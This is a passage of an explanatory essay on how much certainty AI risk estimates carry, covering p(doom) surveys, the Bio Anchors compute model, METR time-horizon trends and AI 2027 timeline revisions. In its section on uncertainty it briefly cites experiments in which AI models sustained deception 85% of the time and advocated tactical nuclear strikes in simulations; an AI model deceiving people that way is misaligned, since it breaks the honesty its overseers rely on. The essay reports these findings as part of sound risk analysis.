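# Quantitative estimates in AI risk policy: how much certainty they carry and how to report it

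## What are these estimates, and when does their form claim too much?

Quantitative estimates of AI risk put numbers on events that have not happened, such as the arrival of AI systems that can do all human work, or a catastrophe caused by such systems. Legislators, AI companies and charitable funders use them when deciding which systems to regulate, how much to spend on safety and how soon to act. Because there are almost no past cases to count, most of the estimates start as somebody's judgement, which an analyst then feeds into a model, a survey or a table.

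Some of these estimates use computing power to predict when advanced AI will arrive. A compute-anchor model starts from a guess at how much computation advanced AI needs, often based on an analogy with biology, and calculates when that much will be affordable. The best-known example is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra released in 2020 while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective.

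Elicited probabilities come from asking people. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some questions asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A person's answer to this sort of question is informally called their p(doom).

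The remaining family sorts risks or futures into tables. A risk matrix ranks dangers by bands of likelihood and severity, while a scenario grid combines the extremes of a few chosen uncertainties into a set of possible futures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports ratings that could be used in a risk matrix. They come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants rated 24 AI risks on probability and severity, and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030.

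### Confidence and chance

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation, and later records could show it to be wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom) estimates, contrasts Graunt's figure with them because they differ in kind. Graunt's figure was a frequency, whereas a researcher who gives a 15% chance of AI-caused extinction is stating a subjective probability, a measure of the researcher's confidence given what he or she knows. The formal rules of probability require only that such estimates be coherent. Someone who gives extinction a 15% chance must give its absence 85%, and cannot think extinction by 2050 more likely than extinction by 2100, but the rules don't favour 15% over 1% or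 60%.

The essay's conclusion that such a number tells a listener nothing about the world seems too strong. Some forecasters have good records on short-term questions, and the events to which they give 17% happen about 17% of the time, so a subjective probability can carry information about the world. The essay grants this but replies that nobody has a supply of extinction-like events on which to build such a record. That is true, but a listener can still ask for the reasons behind the number and judge whether they are good. The essay also suggests that television viewers who hear a strategist put human extinction at 50/50 take the figure for a measured likelihood rather than the strategist's state of mind. This is plausible, though the essay offers no data for it.

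A single probability also hides how much the speaker does not know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains this with a six-sided die. A player has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. A sensible estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of visible faces that have one. But the player knows only that at least one of the six faces has a star and that as many as four might, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

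The roll itself involves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains even when the player knows every face. The three hidden faces add epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would disappear if the player turned the die over. The answer of 1/3 assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. A player with the same evidence who assumes instead that each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not will expect 1.5 more stars, which gives a probability of 2.5/6, or about 42%. A player who has inspected all six faces and counted two stars will also say 1/3, but with only aleatoric uncertainty left.

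One probability is enough for placing a single bet, as a defender of ordinary probability can point out. Deciding whether to pay to see the hidden faces before betting also requires knowing how much seeing them could change that probability. Governments face this choice whenever they weigh acting now against funding research first.

Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the uncertainty in AI risk comes more from ignorance than from chance. Break-ins to computer networks are common enough to yield statistics, but for AI catastrophe there are only scattered measurements. Lohn cites one experiment in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Those are frequencies, but nobody has a frequency for how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would defer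 to a machine's advice. Lohn also cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of worried participants put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. Lohn proposes reporting two separate quantities, Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility, which measures how much room the evidence against the outcome leaves for it.

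### From a guess to a decision

An estimate usually passes through several steps before anyone acts on it. Someone makes a judgement, a model or survey combines it with others, a summary highlights one figure, other writers cite that figure, and an official relies on it. Information can be lost at each step.

When people repeat an estimate, whose judgement it was is among the first details they drop. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes asking the audience at a Harvard event a slightly reworded version of one of the survey's extinction questions. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the audience had chosen to attend, the answer format was different, and AI had advanced for two more years. A newspaper could still report either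 one as what informed people think, without saying which group was asked.

A tentative guess looks the same as a measurement once it is entered into a model. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into how fast algorithms improve, but the rate still had to go into Bio Anchors as a number, like the other inputs.

Following one figure shows how estimates lose detail at the headline and citation stages. Grace and colleagues asked part of their sample a version of the extinction question with a hundred-year limit, and 655 people answered. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, reports a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". It omits the median and the other half of the question's definition, permanent disempowerment. A respondent who thought extinction impossible but feared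 permanent disempowerment could have answered 30%. The overview does add that individual estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty. Its references for the sentence include Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, but not the survey. Cosmos Institute, in an essay arguing that such figures mislead, gives the mean as about 14% and omits both the median and the time limit.

The Delphi result could lose even more context when people repeat it. Its definition of "catastrophic" covers outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which few people would consider equally bad. Readers who don't see the definition will probably picture the deaths. The experts also assumed business as usual, and omitting that assumption turns a forecast of what happens if nobody changes course into a forecast of what will happen.

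Authors' own warnings are also easily lost, because they often appear outside the model and aren't copied along with its charts. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released Bio Anchors, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphics in isolation, partly because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

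The decision that then follows is often a yes or a no, so any remaining range must be reduced to a single answer. A US law of 1936 let the Army Corps of Engineers build a flood-control project only if its estimated benefits exceeded its costs. A project with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.01 passed and one with 0.99 failed, however rough the estimates of benefits and costs were.

### Why institutions bind themselves to numbers

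The Corps is a central case in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian of science Theodore Porter. Porter uses politics to explain why fields adopt quantification, whereas the usual account is that they copied its success in physics. When outsiders are suspicious of a profession, its members can't rely on their own discretion as members of a trusted profession can. They have to show their working, and they adopt explicit rules because rules seem to leave no room for favouritism. Porter summarises quantitative objectivity as using rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective", and on his account heavy reliance on calculation is often a sign of a profession's weakness.

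In the nineteenth century, a British parliamentary committee asked how the state could tell a sound insurance company from one about to fail. Experienced actuaries answered that no formula would do it, and *book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes their fear that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". The actuaries were strong enough to refuse such rules, but American accountants who argued along the same lines in the 1920s and 1930s largely lost. Regulators insisted on standard categories, and the accountants had to set up their own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything.

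*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) recounts that the US Army Corps of Engineers had long enjoyed friendly hearings in Congress. Then electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, began sending representatives to question the Corps's freight forecasts and interest rates. A worse conflict arose on the Kings River in California, where the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same dam. Their different cost-benefit methods gave contradictory results. This open conflict lasted more than a decade and convinced officials that they needed uniform methods.

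Porter also sees some benefit in the rules. In an interview with Adam Florin, *the greatest number*, he says that they enforce "a kind of equality", and that welfare officers with a free hand may favour people close to them. The Corps's troubles also suggest that numbers are easier to challenge than vague words. Its opponents won few battles, but they could attack a freight forecast line by line, which forced the engineers to spell out their methods. They could not have done that to a statement that a canal would bring great benefits. Davis et al. (2010), in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, hold that putting a claim into an indicator can make it more or less authoritative, and more or less open to challenge, depending on circumstances. Disclosure is one such circumstance. Ravetz (1997), reviewing Porter's book in *In Numbers We Trust*, calls the outputs of an analysis meaningless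 when analysts conceal the uncertainty in the inputs, but observes that environmental risk assessment has grown stronger because its practitioners admit how far values and assumptions influence their calculations.

Porter's account only partly fits AI risk. A cost-benefit manual is designed so that any two experts who follow it reach the same result, whereas an elicited probability is a personal judgement expressed as a number, so two groups can differ 250-fold without either breaking a rule. A reader who treats such a probability as the product of a rule gives it borrowed authority, meaning confidence that comes from an estimate's formal appearance and exceeds what its inputs support.

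### How to tell

One way to tell whether a numerical estimate looks more certain than it is is to check where its inputs come from. Graunt used counts of deaths, while Bio Anchors combined measured quantities, such as the price of computing, with guesses about how much computation a mind needs. The inputs to an opinion survey are all judgements, and averaging a thousand of them may cancel some of the errors but does not make them measurements.

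How much an estimate changes with its inputs also matters, and analysts test this with sensitivity analysis. In a survey, the wording of the questions is an input too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two sets of questions differed in a few other ways, as they note, but the events are nearly the same, and an official who read only one answer would plan around a date 69 years from the other.

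Finally, the method cannot have a track record on extinction that anyone could check. But the same researchers also forecast dozens of nearer events, and the dates for those forecasts are starting to arrive.

An estimate that does badly on all three counts may be too low as easily as too high. Critics of p(doom) mostly worry about needless alarm, but a precise-looking figure can also reassure people who ought to be worried. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the date that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats as the middle of current forecasts. The combined survey forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A ministry that had treated either older forecast as a timetable would have expected to have at least a decade longer than the newer forecasts suggest.

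Discarding the numbers does not prevent this. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* criticises people who reason that because a forecast is uncertain, life will go on as normal. The unknowns could make major change less likely than forecast, but they could also make it more likely. Others could trace the errors in Bio Anchors because its inputs were public. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, and the forecast date moved to about 2030. He could not have made this correction if the forecast had only been that advanced AI was "some decades away".

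## How does a compute-anchor model produce a date, and how well did it do?

Cotra's 2020 report estimates when somebody will build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by treating this as a question about cost. The computation needed to train an AI model is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs), which some laws now use to define the models they cover. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, took about 10^23 FLOP.

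### From a brain to a date

The calculation starts with the human brain, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains. Cotra adapted an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and assumed that a machine would need ten times as many, or about 10^16, for the same work. The model learns by trial and error, so the computation needed to train it is the FLOP it uses per second, multiplied by the length of each trial in seconds and by the number of trials. About 10^13 trials of one second each would take 10^29 FLOP. If the model must act for a million seconds, or about twelve days, before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, the total rises to 10^35.

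Nobody knew how long the trials would have to be or whether a brain-sized model was the right comparison, so Cotra used several anchors and weighted each by how plausible it seemed.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight | Approximate FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 5% | 10^24 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, trials of seconds to minutes | 20% | 10^29 to 10^32 |
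| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, trials of up to twelve days | 30% | 10^32 to 10^35 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, trials of up to decades | 15% | 10^35 to 10^38 |
| Genome | Model with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since they evolved | 10% | 10^41 |

The horizon rows follow from the multiplication above. Cotra spread every anchor over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The evolution figure assumes about 10^21 animals with nervous systems like a nematode worm's, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second for around a billion years. That comes to roughly 10^41 FLOP, so the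 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is probably a mistake.

The model also projects how much computation developers will be able to afford. Cotra assumed that the price of a FLOP would halve about every two and a half years and that spending on the largest training run would rise until it reached 1% of the GDP of the biggest economy. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the FLOP needed by a steady proportion each year. Multiplying these trends together gives the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used times the gain from better algorithms. For each future year, the model adds up the probabilities assigned to all the compute requirements that a developer could afford by then. This total passes 50% at around 2050.

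The curve gives the probability that some project could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time, if spending, prices and algorithms followed a "business-as-usual" path. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, quotes this explanation from Cotra in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Cotra expected the curve to be higher than the probability of transformative AI itself for a date like 2025, because collecting data and testing systems also take time. For 2075 it was probably lower, since by then somebody might well have found another route. After weighing these effects informally, Cotra recommended reading the result as "a rough central estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive.

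### Why the growth rate matters so much

A simplified version of the model has a single target of 10^35 FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. Counting from 2020, growth of 2.5-fold a year takes about 30 years and reaches the target in 2050. At 3.6-fold it takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12, which gives 2032.

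A mistake about the target matters less. If the true figure is ten times higher than assumed, the date moves by two and a half years at the slowest of these rates and by about one year at the fastest. But guesses about the target can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The anchors in the table span 17 orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold growth a year, crossing that range would take 43 years.

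The same arithmetic explains why the model gave so little probability to early dates despite its varied anchors. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, a developer in 2032 could afford only about 10^28 effective FLOP. Only the lifetime anchor is centred below that, and it has a weight of 5%. Cotra's wide spreads around the anchors add a little more probability.

### The later check

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's growth rates with figures John Crox took from Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Compute in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms multiplied what that compute could achieve by 3.0 each year, which gives the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute. Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but did not account for training runs getting longer. The large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather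 than the roughly 30% Cotra assumed.

Cotra's figure came mostly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate, partly because large groups of researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody can yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train transformative AI. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would raise the rate instead.

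On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the rest was already in the data. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet's performance had become an easy task.

Accounts differ on how far the older models underestimated the growth of effective compute. Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on Bio Anchors, expected 3.6-fold growth a year, which is also his figure for the measured growth in hardware use alone. On his account, the actual yearly growth factor was three times what they expected. Crox took about 2.5-fold as the original setting of Davidson's model and compared it with a measured rate of about 12-fold, which is nearly five times as high.

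Measured growth rates explain only part of Crox's revision to about 2030. Those rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the target by almost four orders of magnitude, arguing that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone would have moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the average of Crox's scenarios, some of which had slower growth, was 2030. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

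This weakens Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to current forecasts. In the simplified example, that correction raises growth from 2.5-fold to about 5.8-fold a year and gives a date of 2036. Using measured growth therefore improves the forecast considerably and moves the model's date from the 2050s to the mid-2030s, but getting to 2030 also requires a new judgement about the target.

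*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the hard part of the problem was estimating how much computation advanced AI requires, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the odd anchors at the two extremes cancel out and leave an average close to the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with trials lasting hours to days. Neither side can prove its case yet, because nobody knows how many FLOP the first transformative system will need. Alexander tests the corrected model by checking whether it agrees with current forecasts. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those forecasts come from descendants of the same model, and Alexander co-wrote one of the best-known among them.

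### What the critics saw

Much earlier, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Bio Anchors, for all its complexity, rested on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. Alexander judges that this was wrong about Moore's law but right in spirit, because the output did depend mainly on one or two inputs, and Nostalgebraist had briefly mentioned the thinly researched algorithm forecast. Which input matters most also depends on whose estimates are compared. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in a tournament, and attributes more of the difference in output to how fast spending doubles than to any other input both estimated.

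Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered core variables as single values. Ranges would have carried the uncertainty about growth through to the dates. In the simplified example, if the growth rate is equally likely to be 2.5-fold, 5-fold or 10.7-fold, the arrival date is equally likely to be 2050, 2037 or 2032, which gives the 2030s a two-thirds chance. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also predicted faster algorithmic progress. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them, but readers who looked only at the central curve saw neither.

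Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach, and later argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that such forecasts had misdirected funding. In the passages Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation a brain uses is informative only if the first human-level AI uses computation in a similar way, and that a different design could make every number in the model irrelevant. The roboticist Hans Moravec had also reasoned from the brain's computation, and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that Bio Anchors, published in 2020, pointed to 2050, which fits a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

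Yudkowsky was right that a forecast in the 2050s was too late, but part of his argument now looks wrong. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Models have since far surpassed that level, mostly because of the computation that Cotra's model tracks, although developers have also added training methods that GPT-3 lacked.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes many of the criticisms, including that AI almost certainly won't come from one giant run of blind trial and error and that computation isn't the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. Karnofsky thinks it is useful for showing which forecasts would be hard to defend. He argues that by 2060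 developers could afford about the largest training runs that anyone could imagine needing, so it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the probability of its arrival at 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100, and at least 10% by 2036.

These probabilities are themselves judgements, and Karnofsky explained how he made them. "Mildly surprised" would normally mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He also said he could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75% for 2060.

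The errors in Bio Anchors weaken its median more than they weaken the bounding argument, since faster growth only strengthens the case that 2060 is late. The argument's early bound has held up less well. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who gave more than a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and several prominent forecasters now do. Cotra thought there were reasons to regard the numbers as conservative but still recommended treating them as central estimates, which is not quite the same as using them as bounds.

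### Adding a feedback loop

Bio Anchors assumed that people would keep improving algorithms at a steady rate. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy added the possibility that AI would speed this up. It starts from the point at which AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and estimates how long it would take to get to 100%. Davidson's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute.

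Without any feedback, four orders of magnitude take about ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth and just under four at 10.7-fold. Davidson's simulation shortens these times by including a feedback loop. Each task that AI takes over adds labour for research, which produces better algorithms and chips, and these let AI take over more tasks. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the framework as inspired by Bio Anchors and keeps the assumption that capability rises smoothly with training computation. According to Alexander, the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

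The loop made the forecast depend on a new quantity, the share of work that AI can already do. This share is hard to measure, and it strongly affects the forecast, as Crox's recalculation showed. It also depends on how a task is defined. An AI that can do 5% of the tasks researchers performed in 2020 might do them so cheaply that researchers want far more of them done, and research would then speed up by more than 5%.

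### Extrapolating task length

By 2025 forecasters could also start from a measure of AI performance, which needed no comparison with brains. The nonprofit evaluator METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete the tasks that the model solves half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the leading model's horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

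A forecast also needs a starting level and the length of task AI must be able to complete, and no measurement can determine the right length. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that METR measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. If AI must manage a month of human work, or about 167 hours, the horizon has to double a little more than six times. That happens in late 2027 with the 2025 doubling time and in early 2029 with the historical one. If AI must manage a year of work, the dates become early 2029 and 2031.

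The measured part holds up fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 2025 rate. ErnestScribbler worries more that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong. The available data could not rule this out.

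Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this assumption using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the shorter tasks can make later doublings look easier than they are.

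The largest doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or less than two years of delay. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay.

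METR has reported similar results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction.

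Extrapolated dates can also be too late. In January 2026, Cotra published predictions for the year. By March, after seeing METR's result for a new Anthropic model, she found the ones about software engineering "much too conservative" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 448*). She had also underestimated the pace of progress in Bio Anchors, six years earlier and with much worse data.

### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

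The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superhuman systems follow. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later, but many readers took the title for their central estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained when the scenario came out that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that other team members had medians from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario itself to prevent misunderstandings.

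The timelines model behind the scenario gave considerable weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, so AI passes any required task length by then. If each doubling takes only 5% less, the limit moves to 80 months. The date therefore depends largely on this percentage, and a few years of data can hardly distinguish 5% from 10%.

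In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the model on these grounds, objecting that the authors had little evidence for the curve and had put no error bars on how sharply it bends. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but kept the idea that the trend would bend upwards. That idea is reasonable, because a system that can do everything a person can has no longest task, so a horizon measured in human time must eventually shoot up. It may also take fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Neither argument establishes when the bend begins, so the authors relied on their judgement for that.

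GPT-5 was an early test of the superexponential line in AI 2027. Its time horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, and a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the line reached four hours by the end of 2025.

### A year of revisions

Several of the authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, which has since revised its forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

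Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon would be enough to replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would be, and that people disagreed strongly about the bend in the curve. They preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. Their simple version assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a constant rate.

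Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift in excess of 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters far more. In an April survey, staff at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave answers averaging 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. An earlier METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would give a date of May 2029.

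In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave almost the same date, and he became slightly more confident as a result. But the agreement counts for less because he guessed the inputs to all of them himself. He and his co-authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admit they may still have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

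Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts considerably in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They had also judged then that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, but the inferred speed-up was five months ahead of that scenario.

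Their revised dates depend on how they use the new figure. When they kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date for this kind of AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

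METR's estimate is partly a measurement and partly a guess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and that more people, more computation or luck caused the rest.

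Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's range gives speed-ups due to AI of about 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. A reader who sees only 1.7 can't tell that the effect could be modest or large. The forecasters state METR's range at the start of their post, but they filter their simulations on the central figure. A 1.2-fold speed-up would remove much of the case for revising the August forecast.

### Which inputs people can now measure

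Cotra had to project the growth in training computation, but researchers have now measured it for 2020 to 2025. They have partly measured algorithmic progress too. They can measure how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one, but the result varies with the task, and some improvements may not carry over to larger models. They have also measured a trend in benchmark horizons, subject to the qualifications that Fithian and Naam raise.

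Experiments are beginning to replace opinion as the source of uplift estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure compares two AI models on one task, so it can't directly replace the uplift of 2 in Kokotajlo's calculation, which compares working with AI to working without it. An experiment with the same design, but with more tasks and a group that has no AI, could supply that input.

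The requirements are still judgements, because nobody has measured how many FLOP transformative AI needs, what length of task would let AI replace a research team, or how sharply the trend will change. Better data on growth can't settle these questions, though researchers can rule out some of the lower guesses as systems improve.

Some of the new measurements are also harder for outsiders to check than the old guesses were. Anyone could look up the image-recognition study that Cotra used and dispute the adjustment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other forecasters therefore can't fully examine the estimate that most influenced the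 November forecasts.

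## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments about AI catastrophe measure?

Estimates of the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe still rest on opinion, although forecasts of when it will arrive now rest partly on measurement. Researchers collect these opinions through surveys and forecasting tournaments. The organisers choose whom to ask, how to word the question and which average to publish, and any of these choices can change the result several-fold.

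### Four questions to the same researchers

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, as she recounts in the methods *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. In 2022 her team wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of roughly 15%. The team paid participants, and its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept.

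Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One asked them to assume that machines will some day be able to outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other had three versions, and each person saw one chosen at random. The first version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. The second changed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

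| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines that outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
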